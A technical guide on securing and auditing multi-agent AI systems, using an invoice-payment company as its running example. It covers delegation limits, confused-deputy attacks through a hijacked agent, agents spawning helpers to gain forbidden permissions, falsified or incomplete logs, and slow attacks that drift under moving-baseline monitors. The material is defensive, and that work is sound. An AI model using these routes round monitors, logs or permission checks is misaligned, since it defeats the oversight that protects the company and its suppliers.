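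Most people who understand a payment run cannot write Datalog. FORGE can use a language model to translate their plain-language instructions into rules, but the model may drop a condition or invent one. Palumbo and colleagues therefore check that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. The owner of Payments should take part in that check, because a programmer may not notice a missing condition.

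Formal rules can also stop legitimate work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, FORGE cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but it also cut the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 83.7 to 62.5 per cent. In tests on airline customer service, however, the average success rate of three leading models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent. This is probably because the airline rules described how to do the job correctly, so a refusal with an explanation helped the agent fix its mistake.

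### Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent delegates when it passes another agent a task, along with some authority to carry it out. For that task, the receiving agent should have only the permissions that both agents hold and the task needs.

This formula would stop the invoice system from working if S meant the actions Orchestrator may take. Orchestrator assigns payments but may not prepare transfers itself, so the intersection would be empty. The company has to record what an agent may pass on separately from what it may do. For example, the accounts manager, Ms Mendes, might start the November payment run and authorise Orchestrator to assign Payments, and no other agent, transfers of up to 10,000 euros for invoices in that run.

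| | Invoices | Limit per transfer | Number of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator may pass on (S) | Those in the November run | 10,000 euros | Any |
| Payments may do (R) | Any that Matching has approved | 5,000 euros | Any |
| The task needs (T) | Invoice 8841 | 3,200 euros | One |
| Authority for the task (A) | Invoice 8841, if it is approved and in the run | 3,200 euros | One |

If invoice 8841 were for 7,000 euros, the transfer would exceed Payments' limit, and Payments would have no authority to prepare it. Payments would also lack authority if the invoice belonged to the October run, because Orchestrator could not pass on authority for it. Once Payments has prepared the one transfer the task needs, its authority for this task does not cover a second transfer.

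The restriction to Payments matters because an agent can sometimes create other agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which an agent that lacks a permission configures and launches a new agent to take the forbidden action. If Orchestrator could pass its authority to any helper, it could gain the power to prepare transfers by starting a new helper.

A delegated token can carry the narrowed authority. At each handover, the sending agent can ask the authorisation server for a token with fewer permissions, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. South describes two newer formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server. With these formats, there is no clear way to revoke tokens that agents have already passed further down. South suggests limiting how many times a credential works. A token that is good for one transfer can do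 only limited harm, even if it is cancelled late.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions to do something for a party that lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission specified the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

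The same thing can happen between agents. A hijacked Intake cannot prepare a transfer, so it sends Payments a message saying that Matching has approved invoice 9107 and that the supplier needs 4,800 euros today. If Payments acts on this, the transfer request comes from an agent that is allowed to prepare transfers. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this failure, because their training generally does not teach them to question the sender's authority to give an instruction.

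As a remedy, they recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, not just when a task begins. When Payments tries to prepare the transfer, the enforcement point identifies which agent assigned the task. Intake is not allowed to pass on any authority over transfers, so S is empty and the transfer fails. The enforcement point also reads the invoice record and finds no approval.

Rechecking permissions helps with legitimate tasks too, because permissions can change while agents work. Mendes might cancel the payment run after Payments has prepared half the transfers. If the enforcement point checked only at the start, the other half would still go ahead. Reid and colleagues say that a withdrawn permission must interrupt agents that are already working.

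This defence works only if the enforcement point can identify Intake as the sender of the task. If the request names only Payments, the enforcement point has no sender's authority to include in the intersection. The defence also does not help when the authority is valid but the information is false, for example when Intake has recorded the wrong bank details.

### Blocking compared with monitoring

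McCann, who works for the company Mashin, argues that blocking violations is sounder than letting agents act freely while other software monitors them, because a monitor reports a violation only after it has happened. McCann classes software that can stop an action beforehand as an enforcement boundary rather than a monitor.

McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99 per cent of the routes by which an agent can act, the chance that at least one of *n* independent actions escapes it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent after 100 actions and 99.996 per cent after 1,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption of independence is doubtful. Payments uses the same few tools all day, so the monitor may cover all of its actions or miss hundreds made through one unwatched tool. The calculation would also apply to an enforcement point that covered only 99 per cent of routes. The case for blocking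 therefore rests on acting in time and on building the system so that no route bypasses the enforcement point. McCann accepts that most existing agent frameworks would need a redesign to rule out such routes.

McCann also makes a more theoretical argument. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever break a given rule. An enforcement point avoids this problem because it only has to decide whether one request, with a named action, sum and account, meets the conditions. It does not have to predict what the agent will do.

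The main objection to relying on blocking is that nobody can write a rule against a harm they did not foresee. Refusing everything outside a list of permitted actions partly solves this, and a policy of that kind stopped Intake's transfer. But it does not prevent harm from actions on the list. For example, the supplier who splits one large bill into three invoices needs only transfers that P2 permits. McCann concedes that a system can perfectly enforce a bad or incomplete policy, and does not claim to cover the combined behaviour of many agents.

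Some rules are also too vague to enforce exactly. The company may want Intake never to mislead a supplier, but no fixed test can decide whether an email is misleading. Baracaldo accepts that a model that is sometimes wrong may be the best way to enforce such rules. Using a model to enforce a rule such as "do not delete the database" is a mistake, because ordinary access control can enforce it.

The enforcement point can hold a request that is neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden and ask a person to approve it. South suggests holding unusual or risky requests and letting routine ones through. The company might hold a first payment to a new supplier until Mendes approves it on her phone. It has to keep approval requests rare, because people who receive too many begin to approve them without reading them. Most of the agents' permitted actions will therefore go ahead without human review,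 and the company will have to check the records afterwards for any that caused harm.

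## Keeping an audit trail for each agent and joining the trails

Separate audit trails help an investigator only if their entries refer to one another. Each entry also needs enough detail to show what the agent did, on whose authority and with what result.

### What to put in an entry

Suppose payments:02 prepares a transfer of 4,800 euros for invoice 8860, and the money goes to a fraudster. A useful log entry for that step might look like this:

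| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Step | s8 |
| Trace identifier | tr-4471 |
| Parent step | s7 |
| Time | 30 November 2026, 10:06:12 |
| Agent instance | payments:02 |
| Principal | The company, through mendes |
| Input | Assignment from orchestrator:01; invoice 8860, version 2; supplier record 417, version 12 |
| Action | Prepare a transfer of 4,800 euros to the account ending 3306 |
| Policy decision | Permitted by rule P2, policy version 14 |
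| Result | Accepted by the transfer service as transfer 77120 |
| Versions | Model 2026-09, instructions 9, transfer tool 2.3 |

All entries for a task share a trace identifier. The parent step is the step that led directly to this one. In this example, it is Orchestrator's assignment of the payment.

The action field needs to record the amount and the account as well as the kind of action. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that AIMS, the IETF's draft design for agent identity, lists seven minimum fields for an audit record but does not require the details that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. If the log recorded only "prepare a transfer", this entry would look the same as one for an honest payment.

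Inputs take up the most space in an agent's trail, but keeping them makes failures easier to trace. An agent's output may look foolish or sensible depending on what the agent had just read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected logs of 220 failed runs and tested whether a language model could find the step at which each failure began. The model found 30 per cent of these steps with complete logs and 19 per cent without the inputs.

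### One wrong payment in four logs

The fraud began when somebody copied a supplier's invoice, changed the bank account on it and emailed it to the company from an address one letter different from the supplier's. A minute later, the real supplier wrote to ask about an older invoice. If each agent keeps its own log and the logs share no identifiers, an investigator finds these entries:

| Log | Time | Entry |
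|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 10:01 | Assigned an email to Intake |
| Orchestrator | 10:02 | Assigned an email to Intake |
| Intake | 10:02 | Read two emails about supplier 417 |
| Intake | 10:03 | Changed the bank account of supplier 417 |
| Intake | 10:03 | Recorded invoice 8860 |
| Orchestrator | 10:04 | Assigned an invoice to Matching |
| Matching | 10:02 | Approved invoice 8860 |
| Orchestrator | 10:05 | Assigned a payment to Payments |
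| Payments | 10:06 | Prepared a transfer of 4,800 euros |

Nothing connects the new bank account to either email, so the investigator might suspect the real supplier. Matching also seems to have approved the invoice before Intake recorded it. At least one clock must be wrong, so the investigator cannot tell from the times whether the account changed before or after the approval.

With trace identifiers and parent links, the investigator can search for tr-4471 and get this:

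| Step | Parent | Agent instance | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | None | orchestrator:01 | Assigned email 5513 to Intake |
| s2 | s1 | intake:01 | Read email 5513 |
| s3 | s2 | intake:01 | Changed the bank account of supplier 417, creating version 12 of the record |
| s4 | s3 | intake:01 | Recorded invoice 8860 |
| s5 | s4 | orchestrator:01 | Assigned invoice 8860 to Matching |
| s6 | s5 | matching:01 | Approved invoice 8860 |
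| s7 | s6 | orchestrator:01 | Assigned invoice 8860 to Payments |
| s8 | s7 | payments:02 | Prepared a transfer of 4,800 euros |

The parent links lead back from the transfer to the change of account at s3 and the fraudulent email at s2. The real supplier's email has a different trace identifier, so the search excludes it. The order no longer depends on the clocks, because a step cannot come before the step that caused it. However, the links may not put every step in order. If Orchestrator had set two agents to work at once, the links would show that both started after its instruction, but not which finished first.

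The parent links can also miss a connection that runs through the shared database. Suppose the fraudster had sent the new bank details a week earlier, in an email without an invoice. Intake would have changed the account in a different task with its own trace identifier, and the parent links from the transfer would not lead back to that email. This is why the input field includes the version of the supplier record. If the database records which step wrote version 12, the investigator can move from one trace to the other. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) makes the general point that failures are hard to trace when logs record the visible exchanges between agents but not how information flowed between them.

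The software that carries messages between agents should attach the identifiers, because a language model might copy one wrongly and a hijacked agent could file its transfer under somebody else's task. Reid and colleagues recommend that each handover also carry a short, readable summary of the sender, the receiver, the task and its purpose. They suggest testing the joined trails by asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed tasks, then measuring how long they take and which handovers they miss. This can reveal missing links before a fraud investigation depends on them.

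### Who should write the record

An agent that can edit its own log can remove the evidence of what it did, so the recorder has to sit outside the agent. The July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face involved falsified transcripts. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, send every event to an isolated store where agents can add entries but cannot read or change earlier ones.

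Their log includes the agent's written reasoning, which may be deliberately misleading if the agent is compromised. Reid and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on, though they still consider such reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. An investigator should treat the reasoning as the agent's own account and use other fields to establish what happened.

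Keeping the log out of the model's reach is not enough if one program, the harness, both runs the agent and writes the only record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found this arrangement in all of them. It also ran fourteen tasks on five harnesses and gave the records to language models and a panel of people. Some readers could name the fault in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best noticed only half of the researchers' alterations to the records, so a record can explain a failure convincingly and still be false.

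The component that carries out an important action should keep its own record of it. In the invoice system, the enforcement point can log the policy decision, the mail server can log each email, and the transfer service can log each transfer. Ideally, different teams run these components, so that no one person can alter every record of the same event.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

The company may also need to prove that nobody, including its own staff, changed the log afterwards. The usual method is a hash chain. A hash, the digital fingerprint of a piece of data, changes if even one digit of the data changes. The logging software calculates each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

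```
h1 = H(entry 1)
h2 = H(h1, entry 2)
h3 = H(h2, entry 3)
```

Suppose an employee edits entry 2 so that a transfer appears to have gone to the right account. When an auditor recalculates the chain, h2 no longer matches the stored value. Deleting or moving entry 2 would also break the chain.

An employee who controls the whole log can get around this by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards. The forged chain is then consistent and passes the check. To prevent this, the company needs to give a checkpoint to somebody it does not control:

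1. At 11:00, the logging software sends the latest hash, h3, to the company's outside accountant.
2. The accountant stores the hash and the time. The hash does not reveal what the entries contain.
3. Months later, an auditor takes the company's log and recalculates the chain up to entry 3.
4. The auditor compares the result with the accountant's copy. If anybody has changed, removed or reordered the first three entries, the two hashes will differ.

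A forger would need to find different entries that produce the same h3, which is practically impossible with a modern hash function. Entries written after 11:00 can still be forged until the next checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave at most an hour's entries exposed. Digital signatures show which key signed an entry, but they don't replace checkpoints, because someone inside the company may control the key.

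### Finding events that nobody recorded

A hash chain cannot reveal a transfer that never entered the log. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories that leave the same log. In the invoice system, for example, Payments might make 25 approved transfers and log them all, or it might make and log the same 25 but also make an unapproved transfer that it does not log. The entries, hashes and checkpoints are identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only this log can never safely conclude that every transfer had approval.

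Zhao reports the same result in a test from *Hearsay*. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications that the researchers introduced, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

The company therefore needs a second record that the agents and their operators cannot alter, such as the bank's list of transfers, and should check each record against the other. A transfer that appears only in the agent's log may not have happened. If a transfer appears only on the bank's list, the log is incomplete.

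A mismatch between two records does not show what caused it. In a case that Zhao invented for teaching, an agent's signed log passes every check and shows three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have ruled out some of these explanations. A second record also covers only the actions that pass through the system that keeps it. The bank's list does not cover misleading emails to suppliers, and comparing two records cannot reveal an action that bypasses both.

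Zhao argues that a company should decide what would prove or disprove a claim before anyone opens the records. For the claim "Payments never pays an unapproved invoice", the company should specify the policy version, the period, the records to be used and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A single transfer with no approval in a complete approval log disproves the claim. To support it, the auditor has to match every transfer on the bank's list to an approval. If the company has lost an hour of the approval log, the auditor cannot reach a verdict on transfers from that hour, because their approvals may have been in the lost records. Zhao has not tested the method on a real system, but the rules for disproving and supporting a claim follow from logic as long as the bank's list is accurate.

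### When the cause is unclear

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons an organisation may fail to find the agent that caused a harm. The record may be incomplete. It may be complete, but the decisive step is hard to pick out among hundreds of ordinary ones. Or the harm may have arisen from several actions that were each reasonable, so there is no decisive step and the organisation can attribute the harm only to the agents as a group.

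Researchers who test software on this problem need an exact definition of the decisive step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, take a failed run and imagine correcting one agent's mistake at one step. The earlier steps stay as they were, and the later ones adjust to the correction. With Z = 1 for a failed run and Z = 0 for a successful one, agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* is decisive under this condition:

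```
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with i's action at t corrected) = 0
```

If several mistakes meet the definition, the earliest one counts. In the wrong payment, the earliest is s3. If Intake had kept the old bank account, the money would have gone to the supplier.

Chen and colleagues use a different rule when a later agent was supposed to catch the mistake. If Matching's instructions told it to confirm every change of bank account, the failure could still have been prevented until Matching approved the invoice, so they would select s6. Two careful investigators could therefore read the same complete log and name different agents. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps in a run to count as causes, so investigators don't have to choose just one.

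The company should decide before a loss occurs which system owners or approvers answer for which outcomes, as Reid and colleagues advise, so that accountability does not depend on identifying one agent. Engineers still need to find the step that led to the loss so they can repair the system.

### How often software finds the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the first widely used test, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 multi-agent systems. The systems had tried to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. Three experts spent 84 hours in total marking the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their answers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, then tried to find the same agent and step.

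It named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2 per cent when it read one step at a time. Each figure is the best average for that task, and no single method achieved both. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy in finding the step fell close to zero.

Newer methods and models do considerably better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a method on the same logs with Claude Opus 5. The table compares its results with the best GPT-4o results from 2025. Neither model was given the correct answer to the question the agents were trying to answer.

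| Logs | Model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically designed systems, at most 10 steps | GPT-4o | 51% | 17% |
| Automatically designed systems, at most 10 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 55% |
| One hand-built system, up to 130 steps | GPT-4o | 53% | 9% |
| One hand-built system, up to 130 steps | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 29% |

Some of the remaining errors come from incomplete logs. Who&When records what agents wrote but not everything they read, and Chen and colleagues judge that developers could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21 per cent of its cases. In their own collection, using complete logs instead of outputs alone raised accuracy from 54 to 66 per cent in identifying the responsible agent and from 17 to 30 per cent in identifying the decisive step. Letting the software rerun the system from a suspect step raised accuracy on the step to 33 per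 cent. These results suggest that better records solve only part of the problem of hidden decisive steps, which Reid and colleagues treat as a matter of record-keeping.

High scores on other tests need careful interpretation. According to *CatchBench* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs into which researchers deliberately introduced an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because software already finds nearly all the errors in them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found a possible reason. In one set of 311 runs, a simple classifier found every error by looking at the words of each step, without being able to compare steps. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56 to 59 per cent.

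The researchers introduced the errors in a way that left clues, because the agent's written reasoning stopped after the faulty step in all but one run in this set. Models trained on these runs scored almost 100 per cent, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. In a different test, which mixes introduced and natural errors, a word classifier and GPT-4.1 both scored 50.3 per cent overall, but on the natural errors alone the classifier scored 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 per cent. A company choosing such a tool should ask how it performs on long logs of natural failures.

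For now, the software can suggest where an investigator should look first, but it is too unreliable to determine who was at fault. It may be more useful for analysing many failures together. In the hand-built system in Who&When, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they often got individual cases wrong. A company could use that result to help decide which agent to repair first.

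### The cost and privacy of full logs

Logging an agent's complete inputs can take a lot of storage, because an agent often rereads the whole history of its task at every step. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text), saving the full input every time stores 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, or 5.05 million. Saving each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards stores only 100,000 tokens, and loses nothing as long as the log also records exactly which pieces the model received at each step.

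Reading the logs is expensive too. Zhang, Yang and Xu tested a cheaper method, in which simple rules pick out risky actions and a language model reviews only those. The model reviews each one before it takes effect and can block it. The same model had improved the rules beforehand by studying mistakes on other runs. The table shows results for 149 recorded runs, of which 81 were unsafe.

| | Every action reviewed | Selected actions reviewed |
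|---|---|---|
| Reviews per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

The saving is large, but so is the loss if a missed unsafe run involves a bank transfer. Before the improvement, the rules caught only 37 per cent of unsafe runs, so a company cannot assume that its first attempt will work. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since it was 24.2 per cent on another set of runs. Zhang, Yang and Xu included only runs that two separate checks agreed were safe or unsafe, which probably made the test easier than real work.

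Two of the missed runs involved clicks in a web browser. The log recorded the button's number but not its label, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. Selective auditing saves money on reading a log, but the log must be detailed enough to select from. The invoice company could have a model review every change of bank account but only a sample of replies to routine emails.

A full log reveals information about staff and also collects supplier emails and bank details in one place. Zhao recommends that the second, independent record hold only the fields needed to check a claim, and that the company limit who can read it and how long it is kept. In Zhao's sample entries, the log stores the hash of an email attachment instead of a copy, so an auditor can still confirm which document the agent sent.

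Hashes also let the company delete personal data without invalidating the hash chain. The company can keep the text of an email in a separate store and put only its hash in the log entry. For short data such as account numbers, somebody could hash likely values until one matched, so the software should add a long random value before hashing and delete that value along with the text. An investigator can no longer read the email that misled Intake once its text is deleted, so the company has to keep the text long enough for suppliers to notice that their money has not arrived.

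### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty is currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk, but a company should check each use, because the same software could fall under the Act in another job.

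Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A company could therefore have automatic logs and still be unable to show that somebody approved a given transfer. Technical standards may supply some of this detail. In September 2026, an international standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. The AIMS draft requires that any tampering with audit records be detectable, but it is a work in progress and creates no legal duty.

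## Building a behavioural baseline and a risk score

The company uses the history in its audit trails to build a behavioural baseline for each agent. It chooses what to measure, collects data from a period of normal activity and sets limits. It then combines the measurements into a risk score and has a person review anything unusual.

### Choosing what to measure

Statisticians call each measured property a feature. Suppose the invoice company has grown, and Payments now prepares about 40 transfers on an ordinary day. Its features might include these:

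| Feature | Normal for Payments | Worth a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Tools called | Reads records, prepares transfers | Tries to send an email |
| Volume | About 40 transfers a day | 61 transfers in a day |
| Data touched | Records for the invoice it is paying | Hundreds of supplier records in an hour |
| Order of actions | Reads the invoice, reads the supplier record, prepares the transfer | Prepares the transfer without reading the supplier record |
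| Peers contacted | Orchestrator and the transfer service | Intake |

The enforcement point would refuse the email, but the attempt still belongs in the data, because a hijacked agent may try several forbidden actions before it finds a permitted one that does harm. Microsoft's monitoring service for agents, part of its Entra identity product, treats failed attempts to reach a resource, unfamiliar resources and sudden rises in sign-ins as warning signs.

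A behavioural baseline needs separate checks for unusual volume and for first occurrences. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares the volume of a software account's activity with its usual level and also checks for new pairings, such as an account contacting a destination for the first time. One transfer to a new bank account hardly changes the daily total, so a company that measured only volume would miss it. The same study also models which action usually follows which, and raises an alarm when an unlikely one comes next.

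Features must also include the detail that separates a harmful action from a harmless one. In *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI agents that employees run without permission, an agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and made the same pattern of connections. Only the remote service differed, so no detector that ignored the service could tell them apart. Similarly, a transfer to a fraudster looks like a legitimate one unless the features include the receiving account.

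### Collecting a clean reference period

The company will set the limits from a reference period of past activity that it believes was normal. For Payments, this period should cover several month-ends, because the workload rises then. It should end a month or two before the present, so that suppliers have had time to complain about missing money. The company can check the period's transfers against the bank's own list and leave out test runs and any run that later turned out to be wrong.

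*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) builds its baseline only from trusted, successful runs, so it doesn't need examples of past failures. Its measurements come from inside the language model, which a company that rents its model usually cannot see, but the rule of including only trusted, successful runs works just as well with logs.

A fraud that was already under way during the reference period becomes part of the baseline. If a fraudster received one transfer a week throughout that period, their account now counts as a familiar payee. Some methods make this hard to undo. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns the normal order of an agent's tool calls. New runs can add relationships to its profile but never remove old ones, so one bad run in the history would permanently widen what the system accepts.

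### Setting limits

Suppose Payments averaged 40 transfers on ordinary days in the reference period, with a standard deviation of 6. The standard deviation measures how widely the daily totals usually spread around their average. On Monday, 30 November, Payments prepares 61:

```
(61 − 40) / 6 = 3.5 standard deviations above average
```

A common choice is to raise an alarm beyond three deviations, which here means fewer than 22 transfers or more than 58. Monday's total is above the upper limit. If the totals followed a normal distribution, a day this unusual would occur about once in 2,000 days. The lower limit is useful too, since a day with 15 transfers may mean that Payments has stalled.

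Real workloads rarely follow a bell curve. 30 November is a month-end day, and if such days average 70 transfers with a standard deviation of 8, then 61 is slightly low and needs no investigation. *Skynet* (2026), a system for detecting unusual agent workflows, handles this by sorting past activity into several normal patterns and measuring how far a new workflow is from the nearest one.

*Skynet* also sets its limit without assuming a bell curve. It scores all the normal workflows in its reference data and places the limit so that a chosen share of them, say 1 per cent, score higher. The company could do the same with daily totals. The method fixes the false-alarm rate on the reference data, but the rate on future days may differ.

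### Combining features into a risk score

A reviewer with time for one case needs to know which to open first. The simplest risk score multiplies each feature's deviation by a weight and adds up the results. In the reference period, Payments averaged two first-time accounts and one refused request a day, each with a standard deviation of 1. Here are three days of its data, with deviations in brackets.

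| Day | Transfers | Accounts paid for the first time | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 61 (3.5) | 2 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Tuesday | 43 (0.5) | 5 (3) | 1 (0) |
| Wednesday | 40 (0) | 3 (1) | 4 (3) |

Each choice of weights puts a different day at the top:

| Weights for transfers, new accounts and refusals | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **2.1** | 0.9 | 0.8 |
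| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.7 | **1.9** | 1.2 |
| One third each | 1.17 | 1.17 | **1.33** |

The data can't determine which weights are right, so the owner has to decide which departures could do the most damage. For Payments, the second row is probably best, because stealing money through a transfer usually requires an account the company has not paid before. The owner can test the weights on past and invented frauds to see whether those frauds would have reached the top of the list.

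Combining features into one score can also hide an extreme value. With ten equally weighted features, an agent that is five deviations from normal on one and normal on the rest scores only 0.5. *Structural Baselines Matter* scores a whole run by its least normal step for a similar reason. The company can keep a separate limit on each important feature alongside the combined score, and let a few events override that score.

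Microsoft combines its separate detections into a low, medium or high risk level for each agent, and an access policy can then block high-risk agents. All its agent detections run after the agent has acted, so blocking can prevent the next bad action but not the one that raised its risk level.

### Reviewing an alarm

The reviewer starts with the audit trail and looks for an explanation of the unusual feature. For Monday, a list of the invoices due at month-end may be enough. For Tuesday, the reviewer would check how each of the five new accounts was added to the supplier records.

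The reviewer's verdict should affect later alarms. In Microsoft's service, "confirm compromise" sets the agent's risk to high, which can trigger a block. "Confirm safe" clears the risk and sets the software not to flag similar activity. "Dismiss risk" clears the alarm, but the software continues to check for similar activity. This suits behaviour that was harmless this time but would matter if it happened again, such as a security exercise. Marking a real fraud as safe also makes the next one harder to find, so confirming safety needs more care than dismissing an alarm.

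### Whose history to compare with

An agent's own history works well as a baseline when the agent runs for months, but a copy of Payments that pays one invoice and stops has no history. The company can keep a log for each copy and a baseline for each role, then set limits for new copies based on how hundreds of earlier copies behaved in the same job.

The software should score each instance against a baseline for one instance of its role, and score the role's daily total separately, because the total can hide a large change in one instance. Suppose ten instances of Payments usually prepare four transfers each per day, and one day a hijacked instance prepares 14. The role's total rises from 40 to 50, only 1.7 standard deviations above average. If the instances vary independently, the standard deviation for one instance is about 1.9, so the hijacked instance is more than five standard deviations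 above average.

A company can also compare an agent with its peers, meaning other agents that do similar work. If three subsidiaries each have a payments agent, all three will be busy at month-end, and none will look odd beside the others. This avoids the false alarms that would come from comparing each agent with its own history. But it also misses problems that affect all three at once, such as a faulty model update that makes every agent pay invoices twice.

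A mismatch with peers may have an innocent explanation, such as one subsidiary having more foreign suppliers. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system that looks for attacks among the processes and files on computers, has a language model compare each suspicious item with the most similar known item and with harmless items of the same kind. It instructs the model not to treat a difference as an anomaly unless the differing behaviour is itself suspicious.

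### New agents and model updates

A new role has no history from which to build a baseline, and it may have no peers to compare with. Red Hat, a software company, addresses this with AgentTrust, a tool that sends an agent made-up requests before the agent starts real work. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) uses the example of an agent that reports current weather. Ordinary requests, such as one about the weather in Paris, show which tools the agent normally calls, and those calls form the first baseline. Other requests fall clearly outside the agent's job, or just outside it, such as a question about how much snow Boston had last winter.

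AgentTrust halves the score for a request if the agent uses a declared tool when it should have refused. If the agent even once uses a tool it never declared, its whole trust score falls to zero, a kind of override that a weighted sum lacks.

Invented requests may miss tools that the agent legitimately uses only a few times a year, and Red Hat considers agents with dozens of tools an unsolved case. The company also can't tell from invented requests how many emails Intake will send on a normal Tuesday. It can give a new agent a tighter policy while it collects real history, for instance by capping each transfer at 500 euros for the first two months.

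A model update can invalidate an established agent's baseline. Suppose a new version of Payments' model reads every supplier record twice before it prepares a transfer. The change is harmless, but it doubles the amount of data touched, and every run exceeds the limit. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends treating such shifts as a change of regime, after which the company may have to suspend its old calibration and rebuild it.

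Before switching to a new version, the company can have it process a few hundred past invoices against a test copy of the database and compare its features with those of the old version. The company can then replace one copy of the agent at a time and file the new history under the new version number. It should not let the software accept every change that coincides with an update as normal, because an attack might begin the same week. If the vendor changes a model without notice, several agents that use it may shift on the same day, which would suggest that the model is the cause.

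### Fixed and moving baselines

Work also changes gradually, as a company gains suppliers or buys a competitor. A fixed baseline always takes its limits from the original reference period, while a moving baseline takes them from recent activity, such as the previous 20 working days.

Suppose a hijacked Payments agent starts by adding one fraudulent transfer a day and raises that number by one every five working days. After 100 working days it prepares about 60 transfers a day, which is 3.3 deviations above the fixed baseline of 40. But the moving baseline, the average of the previous 20 days, is only about two transfers below the current figure, so the agent is never more than about a third of a deviation above it. An honest company that grew at the same rate would get the same figures, and its fixed baseline would raise false alarms until somebody reset it.

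A moving baseline can also absorb a sudden change if nobody responds to it. If Payments jumps to 61 transfers a day and stays there, the first days raise alarms. After 20 working days, the window contains only days with about 61 transfers, and the alarms return to their usual rate.

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues for freezing the baseline when the company authorises an agent. In one simulation, the share of an agent's actions that used the safest tools fell from 72 to 26 per cent, as it increasingly wrote data and sent messages instead. The policy checks found nothing because every action was permitted, but a score that combined the mix of tools, the riskiness of the actions and the depth of delegation rose from 0.15 to 0.22.

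The simulation supports adding monitoring to policy checks. Fernandez goes further and claims that every practical enforcement system judges actions one at a time, but the enforcement tool FORGE can follow an action's links to earlier events. The proposed reference also never changes, so, as with other fixed baselines, a legitimate change in the agent's work would raise the score too.

### An experiment with control charts

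A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, plots a measurement over time between an upper and a lower limit. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, May 2026) uses control charts to compare fixed and moving baselines on simulated agents.

Their system had five agents, each with a language model (GPT-4o-mini) and a memory of questions and answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and ten had answers that changed from time to time, as with a question about today's weather. Each agent began with a different part of the answers. In each round, every agent picked another at random, asked it five questions and stored what it learned.

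The researchers converted the agents' answers into numbers and measured how much the answers differed between agents and over time. They then reduced the whole group's state in each round to one number and plotted it. Agents had to keep replacing old answers to stay accurate, so the plotted number changed even when nothing was wrong.

The fixed chart took its limits from rounds 100 to 300. As the agents kept learning, the number drifted below the lower limit, causing repeated false alarms. The moving chart took its limits from the previous 200 rounds, and the number stayed mostly within them.

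Helm and colleagues then made one of the five agents turn hostile from round 400. It answered other agents with a planted phrase, which they could store and repeat, eventually doing so 75 per cent of the time. When it reached that rate within 10 rounds, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it took 800 rounds, the chart's limits drifted with the group, which mostly stayed inside them. The slow attack also did more lasting damage. The other agents' accuracy partly recovered after the fast attack, but declined under the slow one and settled at a lower level.

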